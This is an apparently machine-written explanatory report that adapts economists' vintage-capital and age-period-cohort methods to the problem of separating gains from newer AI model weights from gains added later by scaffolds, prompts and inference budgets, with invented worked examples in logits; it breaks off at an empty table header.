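# Separating capability in AI model weights from gains added by scaffolding after release

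## Weights, scaffolds and what can change after a release

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that normally stay fixed after release. What people can do with the file keeps changing as they write better instructions, connect the model to search engines and code interpreters, build programs that run it in a loop for hours, and use more computing on each task. When an AI system does better this year than last, some of the improvement may come from newer weights and some from better use of old ones. Separating the two is a measurement problem similar to one economists faced long ago with factory machines.

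A test from September 2026 shows how much scaffolding can add to a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two programs that connected the model to the games. The first, which was the same for every developer's models, carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep. The second used features that OpenAI provides for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the record when it grew long. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first program and 98.6% with the second. The best run scored 99.9%, using the second program at a lower reasoning setting. The two higher-scoring runs each cost under $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with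 the first program.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official program discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The program also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

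Differences are not always this large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three such programs on 642 programming tasks. The choice of program explained only 0.3% of the variance in which runs succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. The program did affect how much text the models used, with one model using twice as much per solved task in one program as in another.

### How developers make a model and how people run it

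A model's weights are the strengths of the connections in its neural network, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, with much less computing. Developers fine-tune the model by training it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

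A checkpoint is a fixed set of weights saved at one moment. Training produces many checkpoints, and the developer picks one to release. The model's vintage is the date the developer fixed those weights. The term comes from economists, who date machines in the same way. They call progress embodied when it requires a newer machine and disembodied when it improves machines already in place. In AI, embodied progress requires new weights, while disembodied progress makes existing weights more useful.

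Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text, called the prompt, as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces new tokens one after another. A language model by itself only turns tokens into more tokens. It keeps no record between requests, so it can use information from earlier requests only if the next prompt includes it. That is why the treatment of old reasoning mattered so much in the puzzle games.

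The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program that decides what text the model receives. It assembles the prompt, stores and trims the history, and gives the model tools, meaning outside programs such as a web browser, a command line or a calculator. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries it out. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists other jobs, including calling other models, taking a vote among several answers, prompting the model to criticise its own work, and deciding when to stop. A scaffold can be a few dozen lines of code or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

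*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, and every score on a multi-step task measures the two combined. Everyday names obscure the distinction between them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

The inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in. METR noted that these budgets may have been too small for the two commercial scaffolds, which might use tokens faster than METR's own, so giving every scaffold the same budget can put some at a disadvantage.

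A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, but the conditions of testing can vary. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found in *Why benchmarking is hard* that prompts and settings differed between organisations even for a simple multiple-choice benchmark. It identified the scaffold as the most influential choice in setting up tests of agents.

### What can change after release

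| Change | What people alter | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions, examples and hints that the model receives | Same |
| Tools | The outside programs that the model can call | Same |
| Scaffold | The handling of history, retries, checks and stopping | Same |
| Inference budget | The tokens, time or attempts allowed per task | Same |
| Serving | The software and chips on which a provider runs the model | Same, unless the provider rounds the numbers to save memory |
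| Fine-tuning by others | A copy of the weights, through further training | New |
| New checkpoint under an old name | The weights that a product name leads to | New |

Changes that don't affect the weights can come quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a count by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that found popular harnesses shipped more than two releases a day, most of them revising prompts, tools and context handling. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, and on June 24 added a tool that lets it operate a browser, phone or desktop, according to the company's developer changelog.

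Serving is the easiest of these to overlook. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short or returned errors, particularly with recently released models, and that these bugs tend to disappear over time. A model tested in its first week and again three months later may therefore seem to have improved only because the serving bugs are gone.

People other than the developer can fine-tune a model most freely when they can download its weights. Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. Safety testers still often include light fine-tuning when they assess what a released model can do, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights could do the same. This is reasonable for assessing danger. For tracing the source of an improvement, however, the fine-tuned copy is a different set of weights, so its extra score is not a gain in the original model.

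Replacing a checkpoint under an unchanged name causes more trouble, since the user may not notice. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 to 3.8. A program that requested the old model kept working but received answers from a different one. Some names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a June 2026 update to "chat-latest", which points to whatever model of its type ChatGPT currently uses. Even a dated name can be redirected. In May 2025, Google announced that the name for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the May version. A developer then asked in a forum thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), why the responses still carried the March label.

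If a provider updates a model without announcing it, the updated model counts as a new vintage, even if its name stays the same. Measuring how the performance of one set of weights changes after release therefore requires an identifier that the provider has promised not to reassign to different weights or, better, a copy of the weights.

### Names for the gains

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds, light fine-tuning or more computing power when the model runs. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester had not yet found the right approach.

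The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the performance it would reach with a stated amount of further elicitation. The amount has to be stated because nobody knows the best possible prompt or scaffold, so a gap measured against the best possible performance would have no definite size. Testers estimate the elicitation gap in advance. The post-release gain is the measured rise in performance of one fixed set of weights between its release and a later date. To compare such gains with the effect of building a larger model, researchers convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

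Part of a score may come from the interaction between the model and the scaffold, since a scaffold that suits one model can hinder another. This interaction may grow if developers train their models inside their own scaffolds, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest as one possible reason why Claude models did so well in Claude Code. To detect an interaction, testers need a crossed design, in which they run each of several models in each of several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends this design whenever the aim is to judge the underlying model, so that testers don't credit the model with an advantage it has in only one scaffold.

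### Four dates

A model has at least four dates: the day training finished, the day of release, the day of a given test, and the day someone first demonstrated a given ability.

Outsiders seldom know when a model's training ended. The gap between that date and release can be long, since companies also use models internally before selling them or without selling them at all. It can also be very short. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that the checkpoint, the harness and the grading may all still be changing in the final hours before a launch.

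A model's capability may first be demonstrated before or after its release. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. With Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a stronger result came after release. Researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested the model on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42% in a scaffold written for the benchmark and 33% in a general one. About a week after they published their results, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a scaffold built on Claude Code did far better, as they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists 78% for the same model. The researchers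 also corrected some grading errors, so the grading of a test can change after release too.

Most charts of AI progress plot scores only by the model's release date, so readers naturally take the rising line to mean that models are improving. But each score also depends on the scaffold, prompt and budget used when the test was run. If every model ran in the best scaffold of its own time, the slope combines gains from better scaffolds with gains from better weights. Retesting old models causes the reverse problem, because a 2024 model tested in a 2026 scaffold is plotted at 2024 with a score that nobody could have obtained that year.

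The launch of GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, and news reports, including TNW's, compared this with 7.8% for its predecessor, Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a rise of 55 points rather than 92. The other 37 points came with a change of harness and reasoning setting, but on a chart by release date, all 92 would appear to come from the new model.

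Running every model in one standard scaffold removes this confusion, but it also gives a low score to any model the scaffold doesn't suit. Epoch AI accepts a standard scaffold for comparing models with one another, but recommends the leading commercial products for finding out how much AI can do at a given time. Comparing models and tracking what AI can do therefore require separate lines on a chart.

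The answers affect both safety testing and forecasting. Developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and they test models against them around the time of release. If a better scaffold later lifts the same weights above a threshold, the earlier result no longer holds, and developers cannot recall weights that anyone can download. With this in mind, METR wrote its 2024 guidelines to help testers measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement, rather than what it does at the time of the test. Forecasting depends on when an ability is taken to have begun. If someone in 2026 uses 2025 weights to get a result that nobody saw in 2025, the ability could be dated to either year, and a forecast that extends the trend will differ depending on which year the forecaster uses.

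## How economists separate progress built into machines from progress in their use

A country's output rises from year to year while both its machines and the ways of using them change. In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow proposed a way to measure how much of the rise came from something other than extra labour and equipment:

growth of A = growth of Y − s × growth of K − (1 − s) × growth of L

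Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is hours worked, and s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) explains that the shares serve as weights because Solow assumed that each input is paid what one more unit of it adds to output. Economists call A total factor productivity and its growth the Solow residual. Moses Abramovitz had already called such a remainder a "measure of our ignorance", because it includes measurement errors and anything the accountant left out, as well as better technology.

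The 1957 method assumes that a lathe from 1930 and a lathe from 1955 differ only in wear, and that new technology improves both equally. Solow soon came to doubt this. In a paper he wrote in 1958 and published in 1960, he compared such progress to a "time-and-motion study", which reorganises work without changing the equipment, and objected that many if not most innovations have to arrive in new equipment before they have any effect. *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages* (Diewert, 2008) reproduces the passage. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (2001), Solow gave the example of jet engines, which don't raise productivity until airlines buy jet aircraft.

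### Solow's vintage model

Solow first grouped machines by the year they were built. Each group, or vintage, has its own production function, which gives the output that its surviving machines can produce with a given number of workers. Total output is the sum over vintages. Firms assign workers so that one more hour of labour would add the same output on any vintage, because otherwise they could raise output by moving workers from one vintage to another.

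Under suitable conditions, all these vintages add up to one quantity, effective capital, which then enters an ordinary production function:

J(t) = sum over all years v up to t of q(v) × (1 − δ)^(t − v) × I(v)

Y(t) = z(t) × J(t)^α × L(t)^(1 − α)

Here t is the current date and v is a machine's vintage, the year it was built. I(v) is investment in year v, before adjusting for quality, and q(v) is the quality of the machines built that year. A machine loses a fraction δ of its remaining capacity each year, so (1 − δ)^(t − v) of its original capacity is left at age t − v. J(t) is effective capital. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Growth in q is embodied progress, and growth in z is disembodied progress.

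In Solow's 1960 version of the model, z did not grow, so every improvement had to come through new machines. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) describes both that version and a later one in which z grows, which economists use to measure both kinds of progress.

Suppose a firm installs 100 machines of quality 1 in year 0 and 100 machines of quality 1.04 in year 1, and machines lose 10% of their capacity a year. Effective capital in year 1 is 90 + 104 = 194. If the firm had bought nothing in year 1, its effective capital would be 90, however good the new machines were. But a 4% rise in z would raise its output by 4% whether or not it bought new machines.

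Vintages can be added together only under strict conditions. Wilson (2001), in *Capital-Embodied Technological Change*, lists three that apply when doubling all inputs doubles output: the outputs of different vintages must add up, z must be the same for every vintage at a given date, and a better machine must be equivalent to a larger quantity of worse ones. Harper (2003), in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, gives reasons to doubt that real machines behave this way. Two slow computers may cost as much as one fast one, but they suit two users rather than one. Utilities run their newer power plants continuously and their older ones at peak demand, so the value of an old plant relative to a new one changes with demand, which fixed quality weights cannot capture.

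Wages can also change what an old machine is worth. Diewert describes a 1966 model by Solow and three colleagues in which each machine needs a fixed crew. As technology advances, wages rise, and eventually the crew costs more than the machine's output is worth. The firm then retires the machine even if it works as well as it did when new.

### The embodiment controversy

Hercowitz (1997) notes in *The "Embodiment" Controversy* that the dispute that followed was about how much of technical progress is embodied. Edward Denison replied in 1964 that the question was "of little importance for policy" in the United States, because he had calculated that changing the average age of the capital stock by a year would barely affect output. Later figures support his calculation. If equipment improves by 4% a year and α for equipment is 0.17, as Greenwood and Jovanovic assume, making all equipment a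 year younger gives a one-time increase in output of about 0.7%. Greenwood and Jovanovic answer that Denison missed the point, because the right policy depends on where progress comes from. If firms that make capital goods learn from one another's production, a subsidy to those goods makes people better off. If each firm already captures the whole benefit of its own learning, a subsidy may raise growth but leaves people worse off.

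A more damaging objection came from Dale Jorgenson. Jorgenson (1966), in *The Embodiment Hypothesis*, observed, in Harper's summary, that Solow's two models were indistinguishable if growth rates were exponential, meaning constant in percentage terms. A little algebra shows why. Let quality grow at a constant rate γ, the disembodied term at a constant rate λ, and investment at any constant rate. Effective capital J then grows exactly γ faster than K, the capital stock counted without regard to quality. Substituting this into the production function gives

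Y(t) = constant × e^((λ + αγ)t) × K(t)^α × L(t)^(1 − α)

Data on output, investment and labour therefore determine only the sum λ + αγ. With α at 0.3, a sum of 2% a year is equally consistent with disembodied progress (λ) of 2% and no embodied progress (γ), or with disembodied progress of 0.5% and embodied progress of 5%.

Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, says that Jorgenson's position has often been misdescribed. Jorgenson started from the accounting rule that the value of all output equals the payments to all inputs. Critics in the 1990s attributed to him a particular production function for the whole economy and rejected it, but Oulton finds that he never relied on that function.

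The two models make different predictions when investment is uneven. After an investment boom, the average machine is younger than usual, so productivity should rise more if progress is embodied in machines. Richard Nelson turned this into a test in 1964, using the approximation log J ≈ log K + γ(t − a), where t is the date and a is the average age of capital. If the average age never changes, the γ term is just another time trend, and the test can't distinguish the two models, which is Jorgenson's problem again.

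In practice the effect was hard to find. Solow admitted in 2001 that embodiment had "seemed to cut no empirical ice at all". He explained that the average age of equipment changes little unless investment swings widely, and that firms can fit some new technology to old equipment cheaply, as chemical plants often do. According to Licandro's *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, this research collapsed in the late 1960s because of the controversy and the difficulty of the models, then revived in the 1990s.

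### Why age, vintage and date cannot all be separated

Robert Hall stated the problem more generally in 1968. In his equation, as given by Harper, a machine's efficiency is the product of three factors: disembodied progress, which depends on the current date; embodied progress, which depends on the machine's vintage; and deterioration, which depends on its age. But age is always the date minus the vintage, so any two of these variables determine the third.

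Suppose each factor changes at a steady rate. Let D be the yearly effect of date, B the effect of being built a year later, and W the effect of being a year older, which is negative if machines wear out. The logarithm of efficiency is then, apart from a constant,

D × t + B × v + W × (t − v) = (D + W) × t + (B − W) × v

Even perfect records of every machine in every year would give only the two slopes on the right, D + W and B − W, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns. Adding any number c to D and subtracting it from both B and W leaves every prediction unchanged, because c × t − c × v − c × (t − v) is zero.

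The table applies this to two invented accounts of the same machines. In account X, disembodied progress is 1% a year, embodied progress 4%, and wear 5%. In account Y the rates are 3%, 2% and 7%. (The percentages are changes in logarithms, so they simply add.)

| What the observer compares | What stays fixed | What the comparison measures | Account X | Account Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine this year and next year | Vintage | D + W | −4% | −4% |
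| A machine and a one-year-older machine on the same day | Date | B − W | 9% | 9% |
| This year's new machine and last year's when it was new | Age | D + B | 5% | 5% |

X and Y disagree about whether most progress comes from new machines or from better use, and no comparison of this kind can show which is right. The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If machines of every age suddenly become 10% more productive in one year, the jump will appear in the records as an effect of that year.

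To go further, an economist needs an outside fact or assumption. Hall thought deterioration was the easiest of the three to connect with something observable, and suggested measuring it and treating all technical change as either embodied or disembodied. If engineers can supply the rate of wear independently, W is known and the slopes give the other two rates. An error of one percentage point in W shifts D and B by a point each, in opposite directions.

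### Reading quality from prices

The revival in the 1990s used prices as the outside information. In a competitive market, the price of a unit of constant-quality equipment relative to consumer goods is 1/q. So if the equipment a given sum buys can do 4% more work each year, relative to the consumer goods the same sum buys, q is rising by 4% a year.

The hard part of comparing equipment prices over time is holding quality constant. In 1990 Robert Gordon published price indexes for 22 types of equipment, with much of the data taken from old Sears catalogues. He mainly used two techniques. One was matching models, which compares the price of the same product in two different years. The other was the hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory or processor speed, and prices a fixed bundle of features in each year.

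Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital*, was the first to measure embodied progress this way. He compared Gordon's indexes with the official ones, which rose faster, and took the gap as the improvement in quality. The gap came to 3.44% a year for American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. He estimated that embodiment accounted for as much as 20% of the growth in total factor productivity, and that the best equipment may have been up to 23% more efficient than the average equipment in use.

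Five years later Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used Gordon's data to attribute 58% of the growth in American consumption per hour worked between 1954 and 1990 to better equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeat the exercise for the postwar period with this formula for steady growth:

growth of output = (growth of z + a × growth of q) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the weight of equipment in production, 0.17, and b is the weight of buildings and other structures, 0.13. With q growing at 4% a year and z at 0.38%, better equipment contributes about 0.97 percentage points a year to output growth and disembodied progress about 0.54. Their reported shares of output growth are 63% and 35%.

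Machine prices can fall without machines getting better. Solow describes an economy in which machines never change but factories need less and less labour to build them, and another in which machines keep improving but take the same labour to build. Totals and price indexes look the same in both. Economists now often call both cases "investment-specific" progress, since society has to invest to benefit from either. Oulton adds that the price of equipment can fall for a reason unrelated to technical progress in making it. If equipment makers use more capital and less labour than other firms, rising wages push up their costs more slowly.

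### Comparing plants with different investment histories

Plutarchos Sakellaris and Daniel Wilson looked for embodied progress in factories' output. Wilson illustrates the idea with two plants that both opened in 1980 and invested the same total amount by the end of 1989. One makes 55% of its investment in 1980 and 5% in each later year, while the other makes 5% a year from 1980 to 1988 and 55% in 1989. If the plants are otherwise identical and newer machines are better, the second should produce more in 1989, after allowing for wear.

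Their main sample covered 24,404 American manufacturing plants that opened in 1972 or later, with records up to 1996. They knew how much each plant had invested every year since it opened, so they could write its effective capital as a function of an unknown rate of quality growth, γ, and find the rate that best explained the plants' output. They also accounted for labour, materials, buildings, industry, year, and separate time trends for each industry.

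The simplest version put embodied progress at 7.7% a year. Adding energy use, to account for how hard each plant ran its machines, raised the estimate to 16.9%. Also allowing for the disruption after a large equipment purchase lowered it to 11.6%, the preferred estimate. At that rate, embodied progress accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in total factor productivity in manufacturing. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 6 percentage points and a 95% range from about zero to 23%. Leaving out the computer industry lowers it to 7%.

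The result also depends on the assumed rate of wear, as the table suggests. Comparing plants at one date gives B − W, so the more of the gap between old and new machines an economist attributes to wear, the less remains for embodied progress. Sakellaris and Wilson took their wear schedules from the Federal Reserve rather than use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's higher official depreciation rates, which they believe include obsolescence as well as wear. Wilson concedes that the plant data cannot rule out the possibility that the official rates measure only wear and there is no embodied progress.

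In 1993, Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort assumed the opposite extreme, that maintenance fully offsets wear. Wilson calculates that their results imply embodied progress of 15 to 21% a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the price-based studies arises because they use different price indexes. Oulton compared Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell's figures with data from Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who relied on official prices, and applied the same formulas to both.

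| Measure | Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1954–90 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1958–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied progress per year | 3.21% | 1.23% |
| Its share of total factor productivity growth | 38% | 26% |
| Its share of steady growth in consumption per hour | 58% | 37% |

The figures within a column differ because they measure different things using the same data. To calculate embodied progress's share of total factor productivity growth, economists weight it by the fraction of output that goes into new equipment each year, which is 0.073 in Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell's data. To calculate its share of steady growth, they use equipment's weight in production, 0.17. The larger weight also includes the effect of the extra investment that embodied progress makes possible, since better machines raise output and some of that output buys more machines. Hulten's 20% comes from measuring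 manufacturing alone, counting purchased materials in its output, and adjusting both output and capital for quality.

It is harder to explain why the plant-based rates are so much higher than the 3% or so that most price-based work uses. Wilson argues that price indexes miss many improvements. Gordon lacked data for many goods, and neither of his methods works well when a new product changes the features that buyers care about. Harper, though, gives a reason why price indexes might overstate quality. A machine's price reflects all the future income buyers expect from it, so if they expect older models to become obsolete sooner, new models will sell for more than their current advantage in production justifies. Sakellaris and Wilson's range is wide enough that their data do not rule out the lower price-based figure.

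### Gains without new machines, and gains that spread to old ones

Some of the clearest evidence of disembodied progress comes from factories that stopped buying equipment. The best-known case is the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. Economists call this the Horndal effect. Kenneth Arrow cited the case in his 1962 paper on learning by doing, the idea that people become more productive through experience.

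Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a similar case in the United States, the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill. Detailed inventories show that the mill added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, or more than half over the twenty years.

With the vintage fixed, as it is when testers measure an AI model's post-release gain, growth at the mill must come from date and age together, or D + W. This growth shows that old machines can yield more without replacement, but not whether the mill's workers were mastering their own machines, an effect of age, or picking up methods that were spreading through the whole industry, an effect of date. Age can raise productivity through learning while lowering it through wear. Bahk and Gort found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years.

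Learning can also hide embodied progress for a time. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which the rate of equipment improvement rises from 3.5% to 5% a year, but firms adopt the new technology gradually and need years to master it. Output per hour took about thirty years to overtake the level it would have reached without the new technology. When firms didn't need to learn, it took ten years less. They offer this to explain the slow productivity growth in the United States after 1973, when computers were spreading.

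In all these models, a gain either comes with a new machine or reaches old machines without any investment. In *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, a Federal Reserve note from July, Li (2026) describes a case in between. Li assumes that a major new technology, such as railways, electricity or perhaps AI, makes capital of every vintage more productive, but only as firms install new capital.

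Let K0 be the capital stock when the technology arrives, and let A be the factor by which it can eventually multiply productivity. While firms are still installing the new capital, output is

Y = K0^(α − 1) × K

Once the stock is large enough to carry the whole improvement, output becomes

Y = A × K^α

With α at 0.3, a 10% increase in capital normally raises output by about 3%. During the installation phase, the same increase raises output by 10%, because each new machine also makes the old ones more useful. If A is 1.2, this phase lasts until the capital stock has grown by about 30%.

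Li's note is theoretical and does not estimate how large such spillovers are. If they occur, they blur the line between embodied and disembodied progress. An economist who followed one old machine through the installation phase would see it become more productive and would record disembodied progress, even though the gain depended on firms continuing to buy new machines.

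## Applying the vintage method to AI models

Robert Hall's three effects on a machine (date, vintage and age) each have a counterpart in AI. The mapping below is this report's own analogy, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

A convenient unit for a model's ability is the logit, the natural logarithm of its odds of success. A score of p has a logit of log(p / (1 − p)), so 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. One extra logit takes a model from 27% to 50%, or from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. In logits, ability is

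ability(t, v) = constant + a × t + b × v + c × (t − v)

Here t is the test date, v is the vintage of the weights, and t − v is the model's age at testing. The date effect, a, is the yearly gain from scaffold improvements that help every model. The vintage effect, b, is the yearly gain from better weights. The age effect, c, is the yearly gain from people learning to use a particular model, for instance by finding out which instructions it tends to misread and which tools it handles badly.

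Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.9 and c is 0.2. A tester who retests one set of weights each year with that year's scaffolds will see its ability rise by a + c, or 0.5 logits a year. A tester who compares this year's model with last year's on the same day will find a gap of b − c, or 0.7 logits, because the newer weights are better by 0.9 but people have had a year less to learn how to use them. A tester who tests every new model on its release day will see the frontier rise by a + b, or 1.2 logits a year.

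If a is 0.5, b is 0.7 and c is zero, all three comparisons give the same results as before. The third result, 1.2, is the sum of the other two, 0.5 and 0.7, so it can't help distinguish between the two sets of values. But the share of frontier progress that comes from better weights, b / (a + b), is 75% with the first set and 58% with the second.

The same ambiguity also arises outside the study of factory machines. Fosse and Winship report that it affects a vast number of studies of people in sociology and related fields (*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, 2019). Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport encountered it in 1,883 observations of computers on sale between 1989 and 1992 (*Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, 1993).

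A tester can still measure the post-release gain, a + c, without knowing how much of it comes from general scaffolds and how much from experience with the model. The gain is 0.5 logits a year under either set of values. At that rate, weights that score 20% at release will score about 40% two years later. A tester who scores models only at release can measure only a + b, which isn't enough to tell how much old weights will improve.

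Forecasts that continue both trends are also safe, as Fosse and Winship point out for forecasts about people. Forecasts become unreliable when one source of progress stops and the others continue. If developers stopped training new models, progress would continue at a + c, provided that scaffolds and experience kept improving at their old pace. If general scaffolds stopped improving, new models tested at release would gain b per year, and nobody could tell from these data whether b was 0.9 or 0.7.

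Assuming the sign of an effect can narrow the range. If general scaffolds never get worse and people never get worse at using a model, then neither a nor c is negative, c lies between 0 and 0.5, and the share from better weights lies between 58% and 100%. The assumption about c is riskier because once developers write their prompts and tools for newer models, an old model may suit the current scaffolds a little less each year, which would make c negative. If c is −0.2, a must be 0.7 and b 0.5, and the share falls to 42%.

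### Where models differ from machines

Weights do not wear out, so testers do not need the outside estimate of wear that Hall needed for machines. A stored model, run on the same software with the same settings, works as well in its tenth year as in its first. Testers still should not assume that c is zero and calculate a and b from that, because people can still learn to use the model better.

Testers can also run each vintage of AI model by itself, whereas Sakellaris and Wilson had to infer the quality of new machines from the output of whole factories with equipment of many ages.

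The larger difference is that a scaffold, like the weights, is a file with its own date. A tester can run 2024 weights in a 2026 scaffold and 2026 weights in a 2024 scaffold on the same day, whereas a factory in 1955 could not use the working methods of 1975. In the equation, t becomes the date of the scaffold, which the tester chooses.

This suggests a way to measure c that economists lacked. A scaffold written before a model existed can't incorporate anything learned from using that model. So if a tester runs a 2026 model in scaffolds from 2023, 2024 and 2025, any steady improvement from one scaffold to the next is a, or 0.3 in the first example. In scaffolds from 2026 onwards, the same model improves by a + c, or 0.5, so subtracting a gives a c of 0.2.

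The method works only if general scaffolds improve at the same pace before and after the model's release, and if the developer did not train the model inside one of the older scaffolds. The second condition is doubtful for some commercial models, such as Claude models in Claude Code.

The personal computer may be the closest economic precedent, since it is a durable machine whose software keeps changing. Feenstra and Knittel suggest that these changes may lead conventional methods to overstate how fast computer prices fall.

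### What spoils the comparison

A tester can rerun an old model only while someone still offers it or has a copy of the weights. Developers withdraw closed models, and those that remain are not a representative sample of the models released in their year. In Berndt and colleagues' data on computers, 62% of observations were of models in their first year on the market, and under 4% were of models three years old. They warned that computers that stay on the market that long may have strengths that the technical specifications don't capture. If the AI models that stay available are also better than average for their year, comparing old and new models on the same date understates b − c.

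Leaked test answers distort both kinds of gain. If a benchmark's answers reach the training data, new weights score higher without being more capable, which inflates b. Old weights can't learn the answers after training, but a new scaffold may let the old model find them online with a web browser, which inflates a.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much leaks could matter. Zhu estimated how fast the price of AI fell for a given level of ability, using ten benchmarks to place older and newer models on a common scale. Zhu could check nine of the ten for score shifts between model generations that the models' overall ability did not explain. Six had such shifts, which is consistent with leaked answers. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between models a great deal. Under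 one of three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices went from about 53% a year to about 30%. Because a, b and c are all distances, a reliable ranking of models is not enough to estimate them.

Scaffolds written for current models cause a different problem. In one *MedicalHarness* experiment, the model had to find tools with a search function and run them with a special command. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tried to call the tools by name instead. The scaffold rejected calls in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. An old model could do badly in a new scaffold because of a similar mismatch, and the retest would then understate what people could get from the old weights, even though a programmer might fix the mismatch in an afternoon.

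Epoch AI notes that organisations running benchmarks often don't report the prompt they used. Without such details, a tester cannot recreate the conditions of an old test and may mistake the effect of a different prompt for a gain over time.

Economists such as Hall could use second-hand truck prices to study how vintage and age affect value, but there is no similar trade in used model weights, so AI has no comparable market price for quality. Developers' per-token prices are a poor substitute. Zhu found that methods that follow the same models over time recorded price falls of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. New models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Zhu's main estimate is that the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. But Zhu needed benchmark scores to measure ability, so the estimate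 cannot serve as an independent check on those scores.

Prices also differ widely between models of similar ability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. Measuring quality by price would therefore make the open models appear a tenth as good as the closed ones.

### Two models in two scaffolds

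The equation adds its effects together, so it assumes that a new scaffold helps every model by the same number of logits. A small crossed design, also with invented scores, shows what happens when the gain differs between models.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| New model | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Gain from the new model | 25 points | 33 points | |

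Changing both the model and the scaffold raises the score from 20% to 65%. If the tester changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 12 points and the model then adds 33. If the tester changes the model first, the model adds 25 and the scaffold then adds 20. The scaffold therefore accounts for 27% of the same 45-point gain in the first case and 44% in the second.

The 8 points that move between the two are the interaction between model and scaffold. They appear only when the new model runs in the new scaffold, so they can't be attributed to either alone. The interaction is 18% of the gain when measured in points, but 9% when measured in logits (about 0.19 of 2.01).

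| How the tester divides the gain | Scaffold, points | Model, points | Scaffold, logits | Model, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
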